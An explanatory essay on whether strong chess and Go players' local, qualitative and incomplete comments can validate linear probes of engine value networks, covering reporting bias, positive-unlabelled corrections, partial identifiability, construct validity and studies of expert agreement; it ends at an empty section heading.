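# Strong players' partial evaluations as ground truth for probing the value functions of chess and Go engines

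## Value networks, expert commentary and probes

The best chess and Go engines play far better than any human. A modern engine is built around a neural network that takes in a position and returns one number for how well the side to move stands. Human experts have annotated games for centuries, but they mostly write in words and about one part of the board at a time. To find out what the networks have learned, researchers often take a concept that players have a word for, such as king safety, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict it from the network's internal activity.

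Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, show the two kinds of judgment side by side in one position. They built a benchmark for chess commentary written by language models. Each of its 325 test items is a position with a move, and for 125 of them they split an expert's notes into single remarks. In this position Black is to move, with a queen on f4, a rook on g5 and the king on h6, and White has a queen on e7, a bishop on g2 and the king on h1. The expert makes two remarks, first that the queen's check on h4 forces White's king to g1, and second that Black can then win White's queen by taking the bishop on g2 with check.

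An engine gives a number instead. By the usual piece values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), White is one point ahead before the combination and Black is six ahead after it, so an engine that searches a few moves deep should report about 600 centipawns, or six pawns, in Black's favour. The two remarks account for nearly all of that number because the combination decides the game. Remarks explain less of the number in a quiet position, where a player might praise a knight and criticise a pawn while the engine reports a small plus that also depends on twenty other things. The question is whether such remarks can validate what a network stronger than the annotator has learned, and whether they can help people notice when the network's number is wrong.

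### How a network arrives at its number

Most current work is modelled on AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues developed at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its network is a function (p, v) = f(s) that takes a position s and returns a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and 1.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version in detail. The input is a stack of 119 8-by-8 grids, which record the positions of the pieces now and over the previous seven half-moves, along with castling rights and move counters. It passes through twenty blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. The network then splits into two output branches, called heads. The policy head has an output for each of 4,672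 moves (73 types from each of the 64 squares), and the program sets the outputs for illegal moves to zero. The value head outputs a number from −1 to 1.

The value v estimates the expected result of the game, with a win counting 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A v of 0.2 can therefore mean 20% wins and 80% draws, or 60% wins and 40% losses. In Go, which has practically no draws, it can only mean the second, and v is the winning probability on another scale.

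Training starts from random weights and uses no human games. The program plays itself, and when a game ends it scores the final result y by the rules. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

(y − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where π(a) is the share of attention that the engine's search gave to move a. The first term pulls the value towards the results of actual games, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the choices of the search. Silver and colleagues repeated this for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, over 44 million games of chess, in about nine hours.

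That formula has no term for king safety or pawn structure, so if the network encodes them, it does so because they helped to predict results or moves. The formula trains v to predict how games between copies of this program tend to end from a given position, which is not quite the same as who would win with perfect play. In the training run of McGrath and colleagues, the program could resign in 80% of its games once the value head put its expected score at 5% or less, so some of the results the network learned from were decided by its own earlier evaluations.

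### The bare network and the search

An engine rarely chooses a move from a single network output. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the engine includes the value in the averages of the moves that led there. Silver and colleagues allowed 800 simulations per move during training. In match play, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second.

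An engine produces two evaluations of any position, the value head's immediate number and the average that the search builds from thousands of such numbers. McGrath and colleagues attribute superhuman strength to the network paired with search, and say they studied the network alone to understand the "intuitive" side of its chess. Probes also examine only the network, so it matters which expert comments they are compared with. The remark about taking the bishop on g2 is a calculation two moves deep, and such comments correspond more closely to the search's final evaluation than to the value head's first one.

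### Stockfish and the centipawn

Stockfish, an open-source program that has led the chess rating lists for years, originally used a hand-written evaluation. The version that AlphaZero played against computed a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, with tuned weights. The Stockfish developers removed the last of this hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 (2024) and have relied on neural networks since. For version 19 (2026), they trained Stockfish on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Because current Stockfish learned partly from an AlphaZero-type network, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between engines that were trained separately.

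Stockfish also searches differently. It uses a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the Stockfish project. It assumes the best reply at every turn and reports the value at the end of the best line. Silver and colleagues argue that this carries the network's largest errors up to the final score, whereas AlphaZero's averaging tends to cancel them.

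Stockfish reports its score in pawns or centipawns, and the unit no longer means what its name suggests. In its FAQ, Stockfish now defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, while 0.00 means an almost certain draw. If the other half of the games at +1.00 are draws, the expected result on AlphaZero's scale is v = 0.5. The chess site Lichess converts differently. For a score of c centipawns it uses

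Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1).

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses this curve to convert an edge of 75 to 125 centipawns into a winning chance of about 57 to 61%. If that chance is read as an expected score, 100 centipawns corresponds to a v of only 0.18. Comparing a player's "clearly better" with an engine's number requires first knowing which scale the number is on.

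### What annotators write

Chess annotators use a set of symbols to evaluate the whole position: "=" for equality, "⩲" when White is slightly better, "±" when White is clearly better and "+−" when White is winning, with mirror images for Black. These evaluations are much coarser than an engine's. Other marks, such as "!" and "?", grade a single move.

Most annotation consists of verbal remarks, which name a feature, threat or plan, and sample variations, which are lines of moves that the annotator thinks likely or instructive. A variation often ends with a remark, for example that after the knight takes on d7 and Black's other knight goes to h5, White can capture the bishop on g6. The mixture depends on the reader. Hebbar and colleagues observe that annotation for experts largely replaces prose with variations. They wanted prose useful to club players, so they filtered out bare notation and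 one-word verdicts. Any collection of comments has a bias of this kind. Theirs kept 42 opening positions, 81 middlegame positions and two endgames, since endgame notes tend to be pure calculation.

Go has comparable material. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected reviews that volunteers wrote for weaker players, with a median length of 14 words per comment. DeepMind, by contrast, published professional commentaries on the games of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. According to the American Go E-Journal's 2016 article *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, these include the program's own real-time assessments. The remarks are ordinary Go commentary. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, for example, Fan writes that professionals would find one of Black's blocks "soft", and reports two top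 players' opinion that an early exchange is unusual but loses nothing.

### Three ways in which a comment is partial

Such comments are *local*, meaning they concern one area or a few pieces. A chess annotator who notes that a capture on d7 removes a defender of the knight on f6 is describing three or four pieces out of perhaps thirty. A Go reviewer in the collection of Tomlin and colleagues advised that White "should be solid at c8", a single point on the board.

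They are also *qualitative*, meaning they give a direction or a character but no size. A reader can't tell from "Opens up Black's king" whether the damage is worth a fifth of a pawn or loses the game. The Go reviewer's comment began with "Bad shape" (shape is how efficiently a group of stones works together), which doesn't imply any particular number of points.

Expert comments are also incomplete. The two remarks about the queen check on h4 leave out White's extra bishop and Black's two extra pawns. Tomlin and colleagues found that Go reviewers often do not mention an atari, a threat to capture on the next move, because both players can see it.

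A comment need not have all three properties. For example, "±" covers the whole board but is qualitative, while "this wins the queen" is local but fairly exact. Different kinds of partiality need different remedies, so it helps to identify which kinds a set of labels has. Collecting more comments on the same position helps with incompleteness but does little to supply a missing scale.

### How a linear probe works

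Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network encodes mobility, the freedom of one side's pieces compared with the other's. The procedure of McGrath and colleagues goes like this:

1. Take a large set of positions and give each a label, the value of the concept in that position. They used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for tuning and testing, all from human games.
2. Run every position through the finished network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations z at one layer.
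3. Fit the formula g(z) = w·z + b, where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The fit picks the weights that bring g(z) closest to the labels, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns g(z) into a probability.
4. Score the probe on the test positions, then repeat for other layers and for earlier stages of training.

The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful one could compute mobility from the piece locations, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to random labels. The relevant measure is how far the score at an inner layer exceeds the scores of those controls.

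For concepts with a range of values the score is r², or

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average).

r² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that always returns the average of the true values. Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 1 and 2, and the probe returns 0.2, 1 and 1.8. The squared errors sum to 0.08, and the squared differences between the true values and their average sum to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96.

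For yes-or-no concepts, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. McGrath and colleagues balanced their data so that half the positions had the concept, and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Accuracy is misleading when the data are unbalanced. In Hebbar and colleagues' data, 224 of 265 moves were sound, so a commentator who never criticised a move would be right 84.5% of the time.

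Tomlin and colleagues avoided that problem by using ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the concept is.

All these scores measure agreement with the labels. A low score can mean that the network lacks the concept, that it encodes the concept in a form a linear formula cannot capture, or that the labels are flawed. McGrath and colleagues raise the possibility of a flawed label for "threats", which combines the presence of threats with a programmer's opinion of what each is worth.

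### Where the labels can come from

Five sources can serve as ground truth, and they have authority over different things.

| Source of labels | What it settles | Where its authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Legal moves, check, mate, which piece attacks which | Who stands better |
| Tablebases | The exact result with best play, in chess positions with up to about seven pieces | Fuller boards; how hard a win is for a person |
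| Hand-written code | Whether a position fits the programmer's definition of a concept | Whether players mean the same thing by the word |
| Deep engine search | The best available estimate of the result and the best move | The reasons; certainty |
| Expert opinion | How players use a word, and what they find relevant | The value of positions that engines judge better |

Hand-written code can look more objective than it is. Tomlin and colleagues defined a "wall" as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row, but conceded that players' intuitions may differ. They did not try to write rules for *sente* (roughly, holding the initiative) or influence. McGrath and colleagues took many of their chess concepts from the code of Stockfish 8 and called that choice arbitrary, because another engine, another version or a grandmaster would have given different values.

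Deep search has gaps too. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. Its developers say it therefore overlooks some short checkmates until it searches deeper. Press and Golubev still use Stockfish 18 to decide which positions are favourable, and no better method exists for most positions.

Hebbar and colleagues choose among these authorities for each claim. If a comment mentions a threat, their system checks that the move is legal. If it says that a line wins material, an engine evaluates the line and its alternatives. They put words such as "initiative", "coordination" and "pressure" in a category for claims that no tool can verify, where expert commentary is the only reference.

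## What an incomplete comment can and cannot establish

When expert comments are the only reference, researchers need to distinguish whether a concept is present in the position, whether the annotator mentions it, and whether the network encodes it. They want to compare what the network encodes with what is present in the position, but the labels record only what the annotator mentions.

Suppose White's king has been unsafe for ten moves. The annotator remarked on it when the danger arose and now writes about a knight. The mention label drops from 1 to 0, although the king is just as unsafe. Comments can also mention things that are absent. "Black's attack never arrives" contains the word "attack", and Tomlin and colleagues note that Go comments often mention things that did not occur in the game.

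### Why annotators leave things out

Linguists call the gap between what is there and what people report *reporting bias*. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain it with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and stay relevant. For example, someone describing a photograph of a cat and a dog will not add that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, contain a real negation.

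Few chess annotators write "neither king is in danger" about a quiet endgame, so a collection of comments contains almost no explicit negative labels. Researchers who need such labels are tempted to treat a feature as absent when the annotator doesn't mention it.

Collecting more comments of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues tested models that learn from images and captions, and found that larger models and more data did not by themselves produce skills that captions seldom involve, such as counting. Changing the instructions to annotators did help. For the same photographs, some instructions elicited two to three times as many statements about number and spatial position as COCO's did. The equivalent in chess is to ask a player "Is White's king safe?" about every position, which yields a label whether the answer is yes or no.

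### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Most existing comments were unprompted. Positive-unlabelled learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such data, where some positive examples are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) gave it a simple formal basis, using a protein database as the test case. The positive examples were 2,453 records from a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, and the unlabelled examples were 4,906 records from a general database that were not in the specialised one. A manual check had shown that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged in the specialised database too, so treating absence from it as a negative label would have mislabelled 348 training examples.

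Their correction rests on two assumptions. Annotators never label a negative example, and they label every positive example with the same probability c, whatever its other features. In terms of comments, it follows that

P(mention | position) = c · P(present | position).

A researcher can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict mentions and divide its output by c. If annotators mention a concept in a quarter of the positions that have it, a predicted mention probability of 0.2 means a 0.8 probability that the concept is present. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over examples known to be labelled. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, twenty such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so a classifier trained on mentions can rank positions by how likely they are to have the concept even when c is unknown.

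Commentary breaks both assumptions. Suppose a concept is present in 40% of positions, and annotators mention it in 25% of those and, through loose wording or mistakes, in 2% of the others. Even with a perfect predictor of mentions, Elkan and Noto's method would estimate that the concept is present in about 50% of positions.

Unequal chances of a mention are a bigger problem. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) survey weaker assumptions, including one that lets the probability of a label, called the propensity score, vary with the example's features. A researcher who knows these scores can weight each labelled example by the inverse of its score, so a mention that had a 10% chance of occurring counts ten times. *PUe* (2026) uses a normalised version of this weighting. But the weighting requires the scores, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data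 via threshold calibration* observes that existing methods either estimate them or restrict the labelling process too tightly.

Another assumption in the survey is that clearer cases are more likely to be labelled, so ranking examples by their chance of being labelled also ranks them by their chance of being positive. This suits medicine, where a disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, likewise give "more obviously positive" examples as a typical source of bias. But game commentators often leave out what is obvious. Suppose one position certainly contains an atari, but it is so obvious that annotators mention it only 5% of the time. A less clear position has a 60% chance of containing an atari, which annotators would mention 40% of the time if it were there. The chances of a mention are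 then 5% and 24%, so a classifier trained on mentions ranks the two positions in the wrong order.

If a program can compute a concept, a researcher can estimate propensity scores by checking how often annotators mention the concept when the program finds it. A program can't compute "initiative", so the researcher can only estimate its scores from a sample of positions in which players answer yes or no every time. The sample can be small, but without it any correction depends on a guess about how often annotators mention initiative when it is present.

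### Why a perfect detector scores only 0.78

The same example shows how far mention labels can distort a probe's score. Out of 1,000 positions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Concept absent | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

A probe that detects the concept perfectly would output 1 for the 400 positions that have it and 0 for the rest. Its AUC against the mention labels is the probability that it scores a random mentioned position above a random unmentioned one, with ties counting half. It scores the mentioned position higher when that position has the concept and the unmentioned one lacks it, which happens with probability 100/112 × 588/888, or 0.591. The scores tie when both positions have the concept or both lack it, which happens with probability 0.373. The AUC is 0.591 + 0.373/2, or about 0.78.

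A perfect detector of the concept cannot do better than that against these labels. Accuracy is even more misleading, because the perfect detector matches the mention labels in 688 of the 1,000 positions, while a program that always outputs "not mentioned" matches them in 888.

Most of the loss comes from annotators not mentioning a concept that is present. Without the twelve false mentions, a perfect detector would still score only 0.83. False mentions matter more when a concept is rare. If the concept were present in only 5% of positions and annotators had the same habits, a perfect detector would score about 0.68. Probes could therefore score 0.78 for one concept and 0.68 for another even if the network encoded both equally well.

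Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived a formula that reverses the distortion. Let d be the share of mentioned positions that have the concept minus the share of unmentioned positions that have it, here 0.893 − 0.338 = 0.555. Then

true AUC = (AUC against mentions − (1 − d)/2) / d.

With these numbers, an observed AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a true AUC of 0.86. The formula needs both shares, which the comments alone don't supply. It also assumes that the positions in which annotators mention the concept are typical of all positions that have it.

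Other fields have the same problem with imperfect references. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes a classifier that is right for 80% of positive and 80% of negative cases. When it was scored against a flawed reference on very unbalanced data, its Matthews correlation coefficient fell close to 0, which means no better than chance.

Incomplete comments may be more reliable for comparing probes, say from two layers of a network, than for scoring a single probe. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, the classifier with the higher expected AUC against unlabelled data also has the higher true AUC, even though the AUC against unlabelled data is itself wrong.

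### When a probe learns what is worth saying

Mention labels can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose the totals in the table stay the same, but 100 of the 400 positions with the concept are dramatic and 300 are quiet. Annotators mention the concept in 85 of the dramatic positions and 15 of the quiet ones, again 100 in all. A probe that responds only to the dramatic positions has an AUC of 0.87 against mention labels, above the perfect detector's 0.78, but only 0.63 against the true presence of the concept.

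Mentions are no longer random among the positions that have the concept, so the order that Wang and colleagues' result would preserve has reversed. Jain and colleagues' formula would turn the 0.87 into an AUC of 1.17, which would at least alert the researcher, because no AUC can exceed 1. In a milder case, the corrected figure would look plausible and still be wrong.

The input to a network like AlphaZero's covers recent moves, so the network's activations can encode that a player has just sacrificed a piece. Because annotators tend to write about sacrifices, a probe for "attack" might succeed by detecting the sacrifice.

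Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, met this problem in photographs. People call a motor scooter yellow but seldom call bananas yellow, because bananas usually are. A classifier trained on captions learns that habit. Misra and colleagues therefore split the prediction in two:

P(mention | image) = P(mention | present, image) · P(present | image) + P(mention | absent, image) · P(absent | image).

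One part of the network estimates whether a thing is present, and another estimates whether a person would mention it. Against human captions, the combined prediction reached a mean average precision (a score for ranked predictions) of 36.3, compared with 35.1 for the estimate of presence alone, so part of the success in predicting captions came from modelling what people would mention.

Separating the chance that a concept is present from the chance that annotators mention it requires assumptions about both. A 25% chance of a mention could mean that the concept is certainly present and annotators mention it a quarter of the time, or that it has a 25% chance of being present and they always mention it when it is. Comments alone can't distinguish these cases, but even a modest set of yes-or-no labels can. Misra and colleagues used separate labels of the objects in the photographs to check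 their own estimates.

Whether flawed labels raise or lower a score depends on how their errors relate to those of the system being tested. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a medical test can look too good if it errs on the same patients as the reference, and that independent errors have a different effect. An annotator who consulted an engine before writing may have repeated the engine's mistakes, so agreement between those comments and a similar network is weak evidence that either is right.

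### Two value functions that fit the same remarks

Even if every comment were true and every concept were marked wherever it occurs, the labels would not determine the evaluation of the whole position.

Consider a toy value function with two features. An unsafe white king counts as K = −1 and White's bishop pair (two bishops against fewer) as B = +1. The value for White is a weighted sum, V = a·K + b·B. An annotator writes that White's king is unsafe and that White has the bishop pair, meaning the first as a criticism and the second as praise. Two engines weight the features differently:

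| | Weight on king, a | Weight on bishops, b | Value for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
| Engine 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 + 1.0 = +0.6 |

Both engines count the king as a weakness and the bishops as a strength, so both are consistent with every remark, yet their evaluations differ on who stands better. More remarks of this kind, however many, would not distinguish between the two engines.

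It would help if the annotator ranked the features by importance, but even a complete ranking can fail to settle which player is ahead. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that applies directly here. If four advantages A, B, C and D are in rising order of importance, their weights could be 1, 2, 3 and 5, or 1, 3, 4 and 5. A player with A and D leads an opponent with B and C by 6 points to 5 under the first set of weights, but trails by 6 to 7 under the second.

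A real value network also combines features in ways a weighted sum cannot express. In another of Gilbert and colleagues' examples, three elements are worth 1, 2 and 3 separately, but a penalty of 10 applies when all three occur together, so the total is −4. Chess has many such interactions. For example, an open file beside the king may matter little until the opponent has a rook to put on it. So even exact values for every local remark would not add up to the value of the position.

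*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the closely related problem of inferring what an agent is trying to maximise from its choices or preferences. Several functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The paper shows that this ambiguity is harmless if every function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Engines 1 and 2 both count an unsafe king against White but favour opposite sides overall, so the annotator's remarks can settle whether the unsafe king counts against White but not who is better.

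### What comments do pin down

A comment most plainly constrains the sign of an effect. If strong players agree that an unsafe king is a weakness, making the king less safe should, all else being equal, lower the network's value for that side. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) presents a formal language for such "all else being equal" preferences, which can also depend on circumstances, as when an exposed king is a liability with queens on the board but an asset in the endgame.

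King safety is hard to change on its own in a chess position. Removing the pawn in front of a king also changes the material and opens a file, so a drop in the engine's evaluation could have other causes. A researcher would want many pairs of similar positions in which king safety always differs and the other differences vary from pair to pair.

Comparisons constrain the value function more. "The bishops don't make up for the king" implies a > b in the toy example and rules out Engine 2. Decision theorists draw such conclusions systematically using robust ordinal regression. They keep every value function that fits the stated judgments and look for conclusions that hold under all of them. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls one option *necessarily* preferred to another if every compatible function puts it at least as high, and *possibly*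 preferred if at least one does. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes relying on necessary preferences as the conservative approach. Before the comparison, "White is better" and "White is worse" were both possible and neither was necessary. After it, "White is worse" is necessary among functions of this simple form.

Gilbert and colleagues make no prediction when the compatible functions disagree, and the same rule would be sensible for expert commentary. If a network violates a necessary preference, the network is wrong, the annotator is wrong, or the toy model is too simple. If the network favors one answer to a question that the comments leave open, the comments are not evidence against it. Comparisons also don't determine the scale. Doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged, so no number of comparisons can establish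 whether White is worse by half a pawn or by two.

People can also state conditions that a correct evaluation must meet, even when they don't know the correct evaluation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) formalises this for systems too strong to mark directly, with chess networks among its examples. If a person can verify that two inputs are related in a certain way, the true answers must be related too. For instance, swapping the colours and flipping the board should leave the evaluation for the side to move unchanged. A failed check proves that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Passing proves much less, since a program that rated every position as equal would pass this check.

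### Validating a measure without a perfect criterion

Psychologists face a similar problem when they validate a test of anxiety, because they have no perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to validate a test in that situation. The attribute that the test is meant to measure is called a *construct*. Researchers write down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things they can observe, a set of relations called a *nomological network*, and then check the predictions that follow.

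Their example is an invented test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation alone would also fit a test of academic ambition. The case for anxiety becomes stronger when the test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because they make the rival explanation unlikely.

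The same approach would involve several predictions about a probe for king safety. Its output should track players' yes-or-no answers and fall when the pawns in front of the king disappear. It should correlate only weakly with the move number and the length of the comment. If the network uses the concept, changing the corresponding activations should move the value in the expected direction, and by more when queens are on the board. Expert comments support some of these predictions, but no single score shows whether the probe measures king safety. Cronbach and Meehl expected that researchers could usually give only upper and lower bounds on how much of a test reflects its construct.

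Their account also explains how a measure can become more reliable than the judgments that first supported it. People accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. Nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Expert judgment could likewise be a starting point for interpreting a superhuman value function, one that later evidence may overrule. Superhuman results over whole games do not supply that evidence, because they show that an engine is strong but not that a particular direction in its activations means "initiative".

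The standard objection is that this method has no clear criterion for success. According to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), it is unclear which criteria a measure must meet to have construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl allow that a prediction may fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. With such unclear criteria, a researcher whose probe for "initiative" does badly could blame the annotators, redefine the word and carry on.

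Cronbach and Meehl anticipated the charge that anything goes. They require researchers to state the network of predictions explicitly enough for others to reject it, to test any revision on fresh data, and to abandon a claim that keeps failing. As they write, "Rationalization is not construct validation." Smith's fifty-year retrospective, *On construct validity*, credits the approach with better integrated theories in clinical research and sharper distinctions between related constructs. Cronbach and Meehl's requirements answer the charge, but they don't set a threshold for counting a claim as validated. Chess researchers are better placed than psychologists to test their claims, because they can alter a position, rerun the neural network thousands of times and, when few pieces are left, look up the true result.

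Cronbach and Meehl argue that a psychological construct cannot be publicly validated unless the people who use it accept substantially the same network of claims about it. If one person uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one and not the other. Validating a probe for "initiative" likewise depends on whether strong players mean the same thing by the word and find it in the same positions.

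## How far strong players agree with one another and with engines

If two strong players answer the same question about a position differently, at most one answer can serve as ground truth. Few studies have measured how often strong players disagree. In the most relevant recent one, Press and Golubev asked 15 titled chess players to choose between two explanations of why one position was better than another. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

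### A score for explanations, and what masters preferred

Press and Golubev wanted to automatically tell useful chess explanations from shallow ones. They break an explanation into motifs, which are yes-or-no properties, each written as a short program that can run on any chess position. A good motif should be true in positions where a player keeps an advantage and false where the advantage is gone, including in positions the motif's writer never saw.

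The study uses 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish gives the best move an edge of 75 to 125 centipawns and rates an alternative at least 75 centipawns lower. Stockfish then plays on from both moves. Continuations of the best move that preserve the edge are the "positives", and continuations of the alternative are the "negatives". A third group, the "nearby negatives", follows the same path as a positive continuation until late, when the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. These boards look much like the positives, so they help identify motifs that depend on an irrelevant detail. In one case the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the ordinary negatives, but it also held on the nearby negative, where the advantage was gone.

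The language model that writes the explanation sees four positives and four negatives. Press and Golubev then run its motif on 24 other boards (eight positives, eight ordinary negatives and eight nearby negatives) and take the lowest of the three accuracies as the generalisation score. A motif that is right on every positive and every ordinary negative but wrong on every nearby negative therefore scores 0.

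They tested eight language models in two ways. With direct prompting, a model is given the eight boards and proposes motifs. With BinProp, their own method, the model builds a stock of motifs in advance. The program then keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 positions that Stockfish evaluates as better for the side to move than in 100,000 that it evaluates as worse. Direct prompting averaged 0.079 and BinProp 0.235, with 0.296 for the best model.

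Those levels are hard to interpret without a baseline. A rule that answered at random on every board would average about 0.35, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies and chance usually puts at least one of them well below one half. An average under 0.35 means that many motifs fail systematically on at least one group of boards. Still, when Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from ten motifs each, those made from higher-scoring motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

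The human study tested whether masters prefer the explanations that the score ranks higher. Nine of the 15 participants were FIDE Masters, three were International Masters, and none was a grandmaster. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced by each method. The masters saw neither the method nor the score, and the order was random. They made 232 choices.

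| Share of choices (95% interval) | All questions, 232 choices | Questions with at least 75% agreement, 133 choices | Unanimous questions, 71 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| For BinProp | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) |
| For the higher-scoring explanation | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

The intervals are too wide to establish the rise from 60.8% to 77.5%, although a rise would be expected if the score reflects a real preference and the less unanimous questions contain more noise. On a unanimous question all the masters make the same choice, so 71 choices carry far less information than 71 separate judgments would. Over all questions, even the preference for the higher-scoring explanation is barely distinguishable from an even split. The results for individuals are a little more encouraging, since 13 of the 15 masters chose the higher-scoring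 explanation more often than not. Among questions with at least 75% agreement, the preference was also stronger when the scores were further apart, rising from 63.7% for gaps of at least 0.25 to 76.9% for gaps of at least 0.75.

The 63% agreement between masters also limits how often any score can match their choices. Suppose that masters tend to favour one of the two explanations on each question, and that each master independently picks it with probability p. Two masters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is about 0.76. Even a score that always matched the favoured explanation would therefore match only 76% of individual choices, and fewer if masters disagree more on some questions than on others. By the same arithmetic, the observed 60.8% would mean that the score matches the favoured explanation on about seven questions in ten. If masters judged independently,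 a majority of five would pick the favoured explanation about 90% of the time.

Stockfish had already determined who stood better, so the masters in Press and Golubev's study were comparing reasons. These were hard to agree about because two explanations can both be true of a position but differ in relevance. Players seem to agree more about plain facts, such as whether a queen attacks a bishop. Hebbar and colleagues found that pairs of club players gave the same verdict on 73 to 91% of 50 claims, although most of those claims were probably false, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

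### Eight players rate the same puzzles

Agreement can also depend on which quality the experts rate. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026), eight strong players, including two grandmasters, rated chess puzzles on six criteria. Two chess experts on the project had developed the rubric over several rounds of testing. Players solved each puzzle before rating it and wrote a sentence or two to justify their ratings. All eight rated the same 12 puzzles, and for two of those puzzles the paper gives every player's score on two of the criteria.

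One criterion, scored from 1 to 3, was whether the tactical pattern was unusual or instructive. On the first puzzle, five players gave it a 3 and three answered that the criterion did not apply. On the second, the six players who gave a score chose 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so one strong player found the pattern "banal/boring" while others found it "interesting and useful".

The other criterion was overall quality, rated from 1 to 5. The averages were almost equal, at 4.25 for the first puzzle and 4.12 for the second, but only two players gave both puzzles the same score. Three rated the first higher and three rated the second higher. On the first puzzle, only 8 of the 28 possible pairs of players gave identical scores, though 20 were within a point of each other.

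Nie and colleagues picked these two puzzles to illustrate a contrast in the pattern scores, so the figures don't show how much players typically agree. Three players thought "pattern" was the wrong question for a puzzle to which the other five gave full marks, so they disagreed about whether the question applied at all. A researcher collecting expert labels for "initiative" would need to record "does not apply" separately from "absent", or both answers would get the same negative label.

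Averaging would also have hidden the split. Nie and colleagues later trained language models to imitate the raters, one for each of the eight, because the players' preferences might differ. Keeping raters separate is a sensible precaution with human labels too. A probe that predicts the average of eight raters may predict none of them well, and the average may not match any concept that a player uses.

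### What discussion does to individual judgments

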